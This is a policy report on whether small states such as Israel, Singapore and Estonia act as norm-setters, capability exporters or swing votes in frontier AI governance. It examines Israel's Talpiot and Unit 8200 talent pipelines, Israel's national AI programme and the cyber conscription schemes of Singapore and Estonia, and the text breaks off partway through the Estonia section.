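# Israel, Singapore, Estonia and Similar Small States in Frontier AI Governance

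## Why small states matter to frontier AI, and how to tell which role they play

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), which summarises an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide range of tasks, while narrower systems perform one. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models.

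Israel, Singapore and Estonia have no company that builds frontier AI models, but their diplomats negotiate over how governments should treat these models, and their firms sell technology that works alongside them. Their armed forces give some young people technical training that many later use in civilian jobs. The best-known examples are Israel's Talpiot programme for scientifically gifted recruits and Unit 8200, its signals-intelligence unit. It is hard to settle whether any of this amounts to influence over frontier AI, partly because people use "influence" to mean different things, such as writing a rule, selling a tool or casting a deciding vote. Doing one of these is no evidence that a state does the others.

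### What a state without a frontier laboratory can hold

The most useful public count of model-makers comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose hand-picked list of "notable" models feeds Stanford University's annual AI survey. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The web page for the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, probably because Epoch keeps adding models to its database. Both versions show these two countries well ahead of the rest. The group at the frontier is smaller still, because "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier" and a heavily cited academic model can meet it. Stanford's chart covers only selected places, so the absence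 of Israel, Singapore and Estonia does not prove that they built no notable models.

The first asset a small state may have is AI talent. Stanford HAI counts 109.5 leading AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in Singapore, just behind Switzerland and well ahead of the United States at 64.8. Israel has 52.0, despite its reputation. Singapore has about 6,600 of these researchers in total and South Korea about 6,000, yet South Korea made five notable models and Singapore is not listed as having made any. A high concentration of researchers is evidently not enough to produce large models.

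Small places also matter when they hold something everyone needs. Taiwan is the extreme case, since one of its companies, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Singapore is a milder case, with over 70 data centres and more than 25 undersea cables, according to *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary by doctoral student Pong Soon Wu for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international affairs. Wu argues that the deeper a small state embeds itself in the supply of infrastructure, capital and talent, the more a large power would lose by coercing it.

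The same ties also create dependence. Wu quotes an AI developer in the region who wondered what would happen if Western powers switched their models off, a risk that a count of data centres doesn't measure. Foreign companies own much of what makes Singapore a hub. Bargaining power depends on which side could more easily do without the other, and a state that rents its most capable models from abroad may not be that side.

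A small state can also export cyber or military technology without training a frontier model, and it can chair a negotiation when the large powers would not accept one another as chair. In the United Nations General Assembly, Estonia's vote counts as much as China's.

### Three states and a loose category

Israel, Singapore and Estonia differ more than the phrase "small states" suggests. The population figures below come from Israel's statistics bureau (as reported by Ynetnews, 2026), Singapore's National Population and Talent Division (*Overall Population*, 2026) and Statistics Estonia (*1,360,745 people*, 2026).

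| | Israel | Singapore | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 2026 | 10.305 million | 6.21 million | 1.36 million |
| Compulsory service | 32 months for men, 24 for women | About two years, men only | 8 or 11 months, men only; 12 months planned |
| Alliances | Close military partner of the United States, without a mutual-defence treaty | Non-aligned | NATO and the European Union |
| Technology sector | Cybersecurity and defence technology | Regional base for American and Chinese technology firms | Online public services, cybersecurity, uncrewed systems |
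| Leading AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, 2025 | 52.0 | 109.5 | Not listed |

The entries on military service need some care. Service for Israeli men was due to fall to 30 months in January 2027, but parliament cancelled the reduction in 2026; the army had asked for 36 months, according to Israel National News (2026). The figure for women comes from a 2024 article in The Asia Business Daily, *Israeli Men Must Serve Full 3 Years to Discharge*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Govt. Approves Extension of Mandatory Military Service* describes exemptions for ultra-Orthodox men that date back to 1948. In Singapore, 1.98 million of the 6.21 million inhabitants are non-residents, so the population from which the state can conscript is much smaller than the total.

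Estonia has few conscripts to draw on. It normally calls up around 4,000 a year, but cut that to 1,200 for 2026 so that regular personnel could train, according to ERR News' *Conscript callup drops significantly for a year in 2026* (2025). It plans to call up 4,100 in 2027, all for twelve months, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to introduce a universal 12-month military service*. If the army picked one conscript in a hundred for advanced technical work, it would have about forty people a year. Estonia also relies on volunteers. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a cyber unit in the volunteer Estonian Defence League that draws on skills from the public and private sectors.

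Whether Israel counts as a small state depends on the definition. It has seven and a half times Estonia's population and one of the stronger armies in its region, and some lists class both Israel and Singapore as middle powers. *The Mice that Roar* (Griffith, 2020) treats smallness as relative to powers such as the United States, and groups Estonia, Finland, Israel and Singapore because they do unexpectedly well at national cyber-defence. It cites a 2012 index that placed Finland, Israel and Sweden at the top, with Estonia level with the United States a tier below. Griffith argues that these states do well because, being exposed and without great resources, they had already organised civilians, companies and soldiers to defend the country together, as cyber-defence also requires. *State Capacity and Strategic Feasibility under Algorithmic Geopolitics* (Ku, 2026) compares Singapore and Estonia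 with Taiwan and leaves Israel out.

Which states count as "similar" depends on what one wants to explain. Here the shared features are conscription, a technology sector with links to defence, and no frontier laboratory. States that already have a reputation for technology are a poor sample for testing whether military training produces influence, because the sample leaves out countries where conscription had no such effect. Including Finland and South Korea, which also conscript, reduces this problem a little.

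### Three roles and a test for each

A norm-setter is a state that proposes a standard of conduct which other states or companies then adopt. RSIS calls Singapore a norm-setter largely because of documents and tools that Singapore's government launched or co-launched, but a launch does not show that others adopted them. To count as a norm-setter in this report, a state must have made a dated proposal, and the same rule or practice must later appear in someone else's law, contract or testing routine, with some sign that it came from that proposal.

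Capability exporters are easier to define. They are states whose firms or agencies supply other countries with AI, cyber or military technology, or with the people who build it. The evidence is an export licence, a sale or staff moving abroad. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 Israel and Singapore each lost slightly more leading AI authors and inventors than they gained, with twelve-month averages of −1.9 and −2.6, compared with +26.0 for the United States. These net losses are small, and the data do not show whether any of the people who moved were former conscripts.

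The swing vote is the hardest of the three roles to qualify for. A state is a swing vote only if no alliance fixes its choice in advance and that choice can change whether an agreement passes, what it contains or who joins it. If a resolution passes by 150 votes to 10, no single state decided the result, however long its government hesitated.

Consensus bodies raise a different difficulty because any participant can object. Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy* notes that the consensus rule in the UN's recent cyber talks let a small number of states block progress. But a government that announced its objection years earlier has a veto and is not a swing state. Drafting is a more promising place to look for swing states, because an undecided state can trade its consent for a changed paragraph. This can alter the outcome even if the final vote is lopsided. On paper, Singapore has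 the most freedom to do this, while Estonia usually works out its position with its EU partners first.

One state can fill two roles at once. In a hypothetical country of two million people, a company makes software for pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. The country's diplomats propose that every government require such tests. Nine governments write the requirement into law, citing the proposal, and four of them buy the software. The nine laws make the country a norm-setter, and the four sales make it a capability exporter. Neither the laws nor the sales show whether its diplomats acted from conviction or to open a market.

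### Norm entrepreneurs and the precedent of cyber diplomacy

Political science has a standard account of how a weak actor can change what strong ones regard as acceptable. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and describe a life cycle in three stages. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new standard. They need an organisation to work from, such as a campaign group or a UN body, and they have to displace existing ideas of what is proper. Many proposed norms never get past this stage. The second stage is a cascade, in which other states imitate the early adopters because they want to conform, to look legitimate or to think well of themselves. By the third, the norm is so familiar that hardly anyone debates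 it.

A norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted it, or about 64 of today's UN members. Twenty states had accepted women's suffrage by 1930, some eighty years after the campaign began, and around 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Sixty states had accepted the norm against anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 behind the Ottawa treaty that December. They admit that nobody has a good theory of why tipping happens when it does.

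The suffrage case is encouraging for small states, since New Zealand, Australia and Finland moved first and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. The theory's second condition is much less encouraging. Some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to banning land mines because they made them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. For frontier AI, the critical states are plainly the United States and China, which host the laboratories. Even if sixty-four governments without a frontier laboratory endorsed a rule on testing models before release, the models would be released untested if those two did not take part. Moral standing offers a partial way around this, because it can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. The land-mine norm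 also spread without the United States, but other countries make land mines too. Frontier models have far fewer producers, so a rule for them would be harder to establish without one of those producers.

Scholars have applied the theory to small states mostly through cyber diplomacy, where a UN expert group recommended eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour in 2015. Adamson and Homburger (2019), in *Let Them Roar*, study the Netherlands and Estonia as norm entrepreneurs in that field and note that governments often find norms easier to agree on than international law. The Netherlands stopped calling up conscripts in the 1990s, so a state can evidently take this role without a pipeline of conscripts. Crandall and Allan (2015) found that NATO membership helped Estonia promote its cyber norms, though within limits, which fits the point about needing an organisation to work from. They also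 treat norm promotion as a way to pursue national interests, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink emphasised the empathy and altruism of norm entrepreneurs.

Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor chaired the UN working group on cyber security from 2021 to 2025. Unlike the earlier expert groups, it gave every member state a seat, as RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* points out. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the group with three annual reports and a final report by consensus, a directory of national contacts and the terms for a permanent successor body. Chairing the group gave Singapore useful convening power, but helping other states agree on their own text is not setting a norm. A better candidate for norm-setting is the checklist for putting the existing norms into practice, which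 Singapore led, according to The Strategist's *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda*.

The norms' effect is less clear. WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026) judges that the final report broke little new ground, and Digital Watch finds few tangible improvements to security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites Finnemore's own 2011 remark that the normative approach is more like managing a chronic condition than curing a disease. This suggests separating the question of whether others adopted a small state's proposal from whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. The test for a norm-setter covers only adoption.

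### Declarations, treaties and export controls

How much adoption matters depends on the kind of text. Governments endorse political declarations, such as the AI declarations of autumn 2026, without becoming legally bound by them. Endorsement is quick and easy, so many governments sign on, and any one endorsement proves little. The eleven cyber norms are also voluntary, although governments invoke them constantly.

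A treaty binds the states that become parties to it. States usually sign first and ratify later, often after a vote in parliament. A state that has only signed has signaled its intent but is not yet bound by the treaty's main duties. A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, so a state that joins early may take on few obligations at first and learn the main ones years later.

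Export controls are national laws that require firms to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Unlike declarations, they are legally binding, and exporters who break them can be prosecuted. Governments coordinate their lists through export-control regimes. The main regime for conventional arms and dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not a treaty and leaves licensing decisions to each member. Estonia is a member. Israel and Singapore are not, but both draw on its lists in their own controls, so membership is a bad guide to what a state restricts.

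### What the public record shows and what secrecy hides

Procurement records (tenders, contract notices, budget lines and audits) can establish who bought what from whom, often with a price and a date. They are good evidence of dependence as well as sales, since a ministry's cloud contract names the foreign supplier it relies on, but they seldom show how an army used a product. Export policy shows which technologies a government thinks are worth controlling, and published licence totals give a sense of scale, but governments usually don't publish buyers' names or refused applications.

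Diplomatic statements matter most for the swing-vote test. The test requires a state's earlier statements, to show that it was uncommitted, and successive drafts, to show that it changed a text. Even a full set of both leaves out what governments promised or threatened in private, and a delegation that seemed undecided may have had its instructions all along.

Evidence about military training is biased toward success, because former members of a secret unit have more reason to mention their service if they found successful companies than if they drift into ordinary jobs. General migration figures don't correct this bias. Ynetnews reports that 69,500 Israelis emigrated in 2025, but doesn't say how many were engineers or how many of those engineers had served in a technical unit.

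Secrecy also affects some of the three roles more than others. A norm has to be public for others to adopt it, but a sale of surveillance software to a foreign intelligence service can leave no public record. A count of documented cases will therefore tend to understate exporting relative to norm-setting, probably most of all for Israel.

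## Israel's Talpiot programme and Unit 8200

Israel has several organised routes through technical defence work that often lead to civilian technology jobs. The two most famous are Talpiot and Unit 8200. Talpiot gives a few dozen recruits a year a science degree and then employs them in military research. Unit 8200 takes in roughly twenty times as many and trains them in about six months.

Talpiot and Unit 8200 both depend on conscription, which lets the army assess most of the country's talented eighteen-year-olds before universities or employers can recruit them. Matania, a Talpiot graduate who founded Israel's National Cyber Bureau, argues in *Behind Mandatory Service in Israel* (2022) that the purpose of conscription has gradually shifted from supplying enough soldiers to recruiting people with the right skills, especially in science and technology.

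### From school to a first civilian job

Hebrew University of Jerusalem professors Felix Dothan and Shaul Yatziv designed Talpiot after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Israeli military research no longer met soldiers' needs in the field. The army's chief of staff approved the programme in 1979, according to Globes' *IDF Talpiot program excels in producing entrepreneurs* (2026). Palladium's *The U.S. Can Learn From Israel's Cognitive Meritocracy* describes a plan to select a first cohort of 25 from up to 10,000 test-takers. The pool is still about that size, and ISRAEL21c's *The IDF incubator for Israel's future CEOs* puts the annual intake at no more than 60.

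Candidates go through selection as teenagers, and a senior official in the defence ministry's research directorate personally approves each one. They enlist at eighteen and spend their first three years and three months on a bachelor's degree in physics and mathematics at the Hebrew University, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stars of Israel*. Computer science joined the curriculum in 1983. Anyone who falls behind must leave, according to Beliefnet's *The World's Fastest Learning Curve*, which gives the total commitment as at least nine years. That leaves about six years of research and development for the armed forces, so a recruit returns to civilian life at about 27, while an ordinary male conscript is out by about 21. Some stay much longer, and more than 80 graduates have reached the rank of colonel. South Korea has copied the programme.

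Much less is certain about Unit 8200, which intercepts and decrypts communications and is roughly Israel's counterpart to the American National Security Agency. Cordey (2019), in *The Israeli Unit 8200*, relied on open sources, many of them interviews with veterans, and warns that not all of the information can be verified. Cordey estimates that the unit has between 5,000 and 10,000 people, with about 5,000 on active duty at any time, and that its turnover is about 25% a year, or roughly 1,250 people. Sexton and Aspen (2019), in *Punching above their weight*, similarly report that 90% of the workforce serves for less than five years.

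Unit 8200 starts looking for recruits in high schools, using grades, teachers' recommendations and visits by recruiting officers. It also watches Magshimim, an after-school programme for gifted teenagers from poorer areas in the north and south. More than 2,000 apply each year. The first test is a set of puzzles to solve at home, and applicants may look up the answers or ask a parent, because the organisers want people who aren't put off by hard problems. Those who get in attend two three-hour classes a week for three years, with ten hours of homework.

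At seventeen, almost everyone liable for service reports for a day of tests and interviews. The army combines the results into a single score. For men, half of that score comes from a psychometric test similar to the American SAT. Unit 8200 usually wants people at or above the 89th percentile on that test. Promising candidates return for another half-day of interviews and simulations, run by young soldiers from the unit who are looking for their replacements.

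Training runs 12 to 18 hours a day for about six months and covers coding, electronic engineering, Arabic and intelligence analysis. It ends with a project that imitates the real job, in which a team might have to write software to decrypt an enemy transmission, work out what it means and recommend a response. Recruits then join small teams with considerable autonomy and serve for about four years on average. After discharge, many go to university, while others go straight to work. Swed and Butler (2013), in *Military Capital in the Israeli Hi-Tech Industry*, note that job advertisements commonly ask for a "degree in computer science or a graduate of a technological unit". Most veterans return for up to three weeks of reserve duty a year until their early forties.

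A third route is the Academic Reserve, which dates from the 1950s. The army sends selected school-leavers to university first and has them serve afterwards, with three extra years on top of compulsory service, according to the IDF, Israel's armed forces. Baram and Ben-Israel argue in *The academic reserve* that accounts of Israel's technological success have overlooked this route by concentrating on the skills that soldiers learn in uniform. Because these people leave with both a degree and several years of practice, it is harder to judge how much credit the army deserves.

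### Skills, networks, signals and ideas

Service could help the technology industry in four ways, and the evidence for them is of very uneven quality.

Skills are the most obvious benefit of service. Twenty-year-olds in Unit 8200 work on problems that no civilian employer could lawfully give them, such as breaking into a hostile state's networks. This experience would probably help someone who later sells protection against such attacks or joins one of the spyware firms that veterans have founded. But the evidence is mostly descriptions of the training and of what employers say they want, and some of it is unfavourable. Swed and Butler quote a start-up founder who found that the veterans' strengths became a liability once the company had grown.

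The evidence for networks is somewhat better. Unit 8200's alumni association has more than 15,000 members and runs recruiting events and a start-up accelerator, and reserve duty brings different generations together every year. Swed and Butler quote a manager who hired "every person who had served in the unit regardless of the expertise". The strongest evidence comes from outside the elite units. *Compulsory Military Service and Future Earnings* (Asali, 2019) uses the fact that Israeli law conscripts some Arab men and not others, and finds that service raised the wages of men from the Druze minority by 23%. The effect grew over time and was slightly larger for unskilled men. Improved skills did not explain it, and Asali suggests that contacts made during service did. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

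Membership of a selective unit would be a trusted signal even if the army taught its recruits nothing. Investors who know how hard it is to enter the unit can treat membership as the result of an expensive test that somebody else paid for. According to Calcalist's *Israel's elite military units built a tech powerhouse*, partners at American venture-capital firms know the units' internal divisions by heart and often invest millions before a company has a product, largely on the founders' military background. In *Social Capital and the Linkages of High-Tech Companies*, Honig, Lerner and Raban looked for such an effect among 200 new Israeli companies, with and without military links, and concluded that signalling, social ties and knowledge spillovers were all relevant. If signalling matters most, the army helps investors find talented people faster but does less to create them.

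The evidence is weakest for ideas that veterans took from the army to their companies. The standard example is Gil Shwed, who supposedly left Unit 8200's base in the 1990s with a floppy disk containing the beginnings of Check Point's firewall. Calcalist calls the story "near-mythical". Officials have several times proposed that veterans' companies pay royalties to the state, as university spin-offs do, but the proposals failed largely because it is almost impossible to establish when somebody had an idea. In 2026 the Tax Authority was considering a tax on start-ups for up to ten years after their founders left an elite unit, although it had published no bill. The tax would avoid this problem because liability would depend on where a founder served, regardless of where the idea came from.

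### What the "military capital" figures measure

Swed and Butler group skills, social ties and habits of work under the term "military capital". They draw on two surveys of Israeli high-tech workers, one of 4,000 people by the national statistics bureau in 2007 and one of 500 by a recruitment firm, Ethosia, in 2012. Most of the workers were Jewish (95.4%), male (65%) and under 40 (75%), and 90% had done military service, compared with about 60% of the population as a whole. They conclude that military capital best explains this profile.

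Judging by the same numbers, most of that gap seems to exist because few Arab citizens or Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) worked in high-tech. The two groups made up about 30% of the population, and few of their members served in the army. Leaving them out raises the share of veterans in the population from 60% to about 86% (60 of every 70 people), close to the industry's 90%. Lack of military service may be one reason so few of them worked in the industry, but differences in schooling, language and place of residence could produce the same result.

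It is harder to dismiss Swed and Butler's finding that about 60% of the workers had served in combat or technological units, which accounted for only about 20% of servicemen. Infantry soldiers don't learn to program, so training can't fully explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to contacts and attitudes. The army also steers strong recruits into combat units. The Algemeiner's *Israeli Recruits From High Socio-Economic Tiers Likelier to Join Combat, Tech Units* reports that 81% of men who are fit for combat and score 70 or more on the army's intelligence test, which runs from 10 to 90, end up in combat units. Many of them would presumably have been good candidates for high-tech jobs anyway.

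Swed and Butler also found that only 49% of workers had a degree, and inferred that education matters less than military background. Mazuz-Harpaz and Krill's Hebrew-language study, *The Springboard to High-Tech* (2020), suggests otherwise. It used administrative records on everyone born in Israel between 1975 and 1985, and found that high-tech workers were especially likely to have degrees, particularly in computer science and electrical engineering. People who had taken computer science at school were also much more likely to study those subjects at university. These records, which cover eleven birth years, are better evidence than two surveys, and they suggest that part of the path into the industry begins before military service.

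### Would they have succeeded anyway?

In April 2026, Globes reported on a study of Talpiot graduates by Omer Doron, who graduated from the programme, and Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford University. About a quarter of the graduates had become entrepreneurs and 9% were professors. About 3% had founded a company worth more than $1 billion, compared with 0.6% of graduates from Stanford's MBA programme.

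The comparison with Stanford is of little use for judging what Talpiot adds. The programme accepts about one candidate in 170, and the candidates are already among the best mathematics and physics pupils in the country. Those admitted would probably have done very well at a university too. It would be more informative to compare the last candidates admitted with those who narrowly missed admission, since the two groups should be alike in almost everything except the training.

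The numbers are also small. LittleSis' *Psagot Program and Israel Defense Forces have/had a hierarchical relationship* reproduces a defence ministry text that gives 850 graduates by 2013 and an intake of 50 a year. That implies about 1,500 graduates by 2026, so 3% is about 45 people, several of whom share a company. Three of the four founders of Wiz, the cybersecurity firm Google bought for $32 billion, went through Talpiot.

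Research on wages deals with selection more carefully, but it covers military service in general. *Military Service and Future Earnings Revisited* uses the legal exemptions for married women and ultra-Orthodox men to estimate that service raises pay by 11.6% for men and 4.6% for women. It also suggests that people who choose to avoid service have the most to lose by serving. A simple comparison of veterans with non-veterans would then understate the benefit, the opposite of what the selection objection predicts. These estimates are not very stable, since Asali later put the premium for women at 9.9% in *Military service and future earnings*.

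None of this settles the matter for Talpiot or Unit 8200, because the army deliberately selects top scorers for elite units in a separate step. Selection probably explains much of their veterans' success, but the units may also contribute to it. They offer practice against real adversaries that is hard to get elsewhere, and investors' trust in a veteran is worth money whether or not that founder deserves it more than other candidates. Nobody can say how much of the veterans' success is due to the army, and a government that copied the training without the compulsory testing of whole age groups might get much less out of it.

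Haredi women show that people can enter high tech without military service, from which they are generally exempt. Debowy, Epstein and Weiss (2025) found in *Employment in the High-Tech Sector and Technology Occupations* that Haredi women held technology jobs in high-tech services at about the same rate as other Jewish women. Haredi men held them at a much lower rate than other Jewish men. Non-Haredi Jewish men made up 61% of the high-tech workforce but about 35% of the working-age population, while Arab women's share of the workforce was about a tenth of their share of the working-age population.

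The army's technical units draw on an even narrower group. The Algemeiner reports that 9.63% of male recruits from the highest of ten socio-economic tiers joined technology units, compared with 0.22% from the lowest, and that no women from the lowest tier did. Some of this gap begins at school. Madan, an Israeli website, cites official figures showing that 88% of high schools in affluent areas teach physics, compared with 59% of schools with poorer pupils. Girls are about 40% of pupils on the school track that leads to high-tech, but women hold only 14% of the army's advanced technological posts, according to the Aaron Institute for Economic Policy's *How to Encourage Women to Choose Excellence Tracks Leading to High Tech* (2024).

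Most Arab citizens never enter the competition, because the draft does not apply to them. Mazuz-Harpaz and Krill found that Arabs and women face barriers in the industry even after studying the right subjects, as one would expect if employers rely on army contacts and credentials. Unit 8200's alumni accelerator accepts Arab and Haredi founders, but it can't give them four years of shared service with the people who do the hiring.

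### Why success in cybersecurity has not produced frontier AI

Cordey counts more than 1,000 companies founded by Unit 8200 veterans, including Check Point and Palo Alto Networks. None of the well-known ones builds frontier models. In Sherman's *Israel playing catch-up in AI after two years of war*, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute explains that a person can take an army course and start developing a cybersecurity product, whereas AI needs a deeper base of academic research.

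Money and equipment matter at least as much as experience in a secret unit, which does not provide either. A few people who know how attackers think can build a first security product on ordinary computers, but building a useful frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors and a great deal of electricity. Israel's planned national supercomputer has about 4,000 processors, and RISE Israel, a policy institute, told Sherman that it would have to be 10 to 20 times larger for the country's AI industry to compete globally. Even Unit 8200 has used Microsoft's cloud.

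Talpiot looks better suited to AI research, since its recruits take a demanding science degree and half of those who finish a doctorate become professors. But it produces about fifty graduates a year, who each owe the army six more years. The Nagel Committee, a government panel on AI, judged that Israel could not compete without a stronger academic core.

Israel has a large AI industry. Sherman reports between 2,000 and 2,300 companies that focus on AI. They make up about 30% of the technology sector but account for about 47% of its investment rounds. More than 400 foreign research centres operate in the country, including those of Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Israel seems to be good at applying AI and supplying engineers to foreign companies, which is different from training the most capable models.

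Erez Askal, a former head of the visual intelligence unit, Unit 9900, became Israel's first AI chief in October 2025. In a speech in June 2026, he said that the great powers were absorbed in a race over research, energy and models, and that Israel's advantage lay in applying AI to physical things such as aircraft and drip irrigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI* gives three reasons for Israel's slow start, which it says Askal's position prevents him from giving in public. Israel has little room for data centres and few natural resources to power them. The third reason is that private firms led the way in cybersecurity while the government followed, whereas large AI projects need heavy state investment, which Israeli governments are slow to provide. This implies that success in cybersecurity taught the state to let private firms lead, a habit that does not suit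 large AI projects.

### The Nagel Committee and the national AI programme

The committee, led by the retired brigadier-general Jacob Nagel, called in its August 2025 report for 25 billion shekels (about $6.6 billion) over five years. The government then set up a National AI Directorate, led by Askal, in the prime minister's office, and approved a national programme on 16 June 2026. Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026) lists the programme's main provisions: a goal of 100,000 processors, a national quantum computer, a National AI Institute to connect universities with industry and investors, training from school onwards, and more partnerships abroad. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu promised to turn Israel into an AI superpower "just as we did with cyber".

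The directorate gave details in August. *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*, an analysis by Globes journalist Assaf Gilead that ran in The Jerusalem Post, found that they showed much smaller plans than promised. The table follows Gilead's account.

| | Nagel's plan, 2025 | The directorate's plan, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 25 billion shekels over five years | No itemised budget |
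| Computing | 18 billion shekels for a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips within two years | Up to 100,000 Nvidia processors within a few years, at an undisclosed cost |
| Researchers | 2 billion shekels to bring experts home and develop new ones | 100 scientists to return, of whom three had committed themselves |
| Training | 1 billion shekels for high schools and the army | 30 hours of AI lessons a year in the eighth and ninth grades |

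Gilead's analysis, written as an election approached, is openly scornful of the government, but the budget is in fact missing, and that matters most for the processors. Nagel's figures work out at 300,000 shekels per processor, including the machine around it. At that price, 100,000 processors would cost 30 billion shekels, more than Nagel wanted for everything. Prices may fall, and private companies may pay part of the bill, since Askal's directorate sees its job mainly as coordinating firms and cutting red tape. Without a budget figure or a contract, the goal is a statement of intent. The only sum Gilead could attach to the new institute was in the tens of millions of shekels.

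### Emigration and the frontier laboratories

Funding would not solve the problem if the people trained with it then left. Sherman cites a finding by the Israel Innovation Authority, a state agency, that about 8,300 high-tech workers, or 2.1% of the high-tech workforce, left the country for at least a year between October 2023 and July 2024. Israeli technology companies now employ more people abroad (about 440,000) than at home (about 400,000). The share of new Israeli start-ups that incorporated in Israel also fell, from 74% in 2022 to half in 2024, according to figures that Calcalist cites from a law firm and a valuation firm.

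Efforts to reverse the flow have been modest. One scheme set aside about 7 million shekels to attract at least 200 foreign AI specialists to Israeli start-ups over three years. That is about 35,000 shekels ($10,000) per specialist, which is unlikely to tempt anyone with an offer from an American laboratory.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the Israelis working at frontier laboratories, let alone one that separates veterans of technical units from everyone else. Individual cases are a poor substitute. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, grew up in Jerusalem but moved to Canada at sixteen, before he was old enough for the army. A count of emigrants would also miss the engineers who work for Google or Nvidia in Israel. These engineers add to the capabilities of American companies as emigrants to California do, but their contribution does not appear in export licences or migration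 tables.

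## Technical military service in Singapore, Estonia, Finland and South Korea

Israel's elite units can turn talented school-leavers into specialists because the recruits serve for years. Estonia and Finland discharge their conscripts within a year, so their armed forces mostly look for people who already have the skills. Singapore and South Korea ask selected recruits to serve longer than other conscripts, and in return help them towards a degree or a research career.

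These schemes count as talent pipelines only if the armed forces improve recruits' skills and many of those recruits then move into civilian technology jobs. The first condition is easier to check, because defence ministries tend to describe their courses in detail but say little about what people do afterwards.

### Singapore: four years of service and half a degree

Singapore's Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) launched a scheme in February 2018 for conscripts who could help protect its networks and those of the armed forces, according to MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* on the programme. Conscripts serve at one of two levels. Cyber Operators serve the standard two years and monitor networks for threats. Cyber Specialists sign a contract for three or four years. They also investigate break-ins, analyse malicious software and attack their own side's systems to find weak points.

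The longer contract need not delay a degree. According to the Digital and Intelligence Service's recruitment page, *Cyber Specialist (CySpec)*, specialists study part-time at one of four universities, usually for up to two days a week, and MINDEF pays the fees. Someone on a four-year contract can earn about half the credits for a degree and finish the rest in two more years. The total is six years, the same as for a conscript who serves two years and then takes a four-year degree. Specialists also receive a regular soldier's salary after a minimum period, and once the contract ends, their only remaining obligation is ordinary reserve duty.

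Candidates apply a year before they enlist and take tests of aptitude and cybersecurity skill. The armed forces expect them to have some knowledge already, and experience with programming, cryptography or malware helps. The scheme therefore selects partly for what teenagers have learned elsewhere, though it then trains them for much longer than Estonia or Finland could.

The intake is small. *New Cyber Defence Scheme for NSFs to Be Launched*, an article in the armed forces' magazine Pioneer, gave a first-year target of about 60 operators and 60 specialists, with the number of specialists rising to about 90 a year. The actual intake may have differed. MINDEF has since added two more routes, which the Digital and Intelligence Service's *Work-Learn Scheme* describes. A four-year scheme for people interested in AI and software development began in 2022. The other, from 2024, takes polytechnic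 students on cybersecurity courses for three years and three months.

Singapore created the Digital and Intelligence Service in October 2022 by merging its military intelligence, communications and cyber units into a fourth branch alongside the army, navy and air force. In February 2026, 1,020 cadets graduated as "specialists", Singapore's general term for non-commissioned officers. Batam News Asia's *SAF Cyber Graduates* (2026) reports that 118 of them came from the new branch. That figure covers all the branch's trades, so it does not show how many came through the cyber schemes.

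One of the graduates, Khaimelruzzaman Kamaruzzaman, a 20-year-old polytechnic student, did his final-year internship during his military service, where he learned digital forensics and supported a live cyber-defence operation. His next posting was to a team that investigates incidents alongside the civilian Cyber Security Agency. Another, 19-year-old Goh Hern Yee, divided his week between a degree in information systems and the armed forces' AI centre, where he was about to train models to sort images. He found the military courses often went deeper than the university's.

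Two civilian bodies do much of Singapore's longer-term defence engineering. The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) buys and develops systems for the armed forces, and DSO National Laboratories does research. Both recruit graduates directly, often through scholarships that require several years' work. Because Singapore relies on employees for military research, which Israel partly staffs with soldiers from Talpiot, its conscript schemes mainly have to supply people who can run and defend networks. DSTA and DSO also compete with private companies to hire former specialists.

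Of the four countries' schemes, this one is the closest in design to Unit 8200. The state picks people young, trains them, uses them for several years and then releases them. On its recruitment page, it promises specialists a good start in the cybersecurity industry but gives no employment figures, so the second half of the definition remains unproven. It is also early to expect much, because a conscript who enlisted in 2018 on a four-year contract and then took two years to finish a degree would have graduated in about 2024, whereas Unit 8200 veterans have been founding companies since the 1990s.

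### Estonia: an army that borrows its programmers

Estonia's cyber conscription began in 2014, when the armed forces were modernising their computer systems and needed extra staff. They assigned a squad of conscripts with the right background to IT support, and those with more experience later moved on to programming. *Cyber Conscription* (Hurt and Sõmer, 2021) describes these beginnings in a comparison of six European countries. Estonia set up a Cyber Command in August 2018, and cyber conscripts now serve there. It runs and protects the defence ministry's information systems and conducts cyber and information operations.

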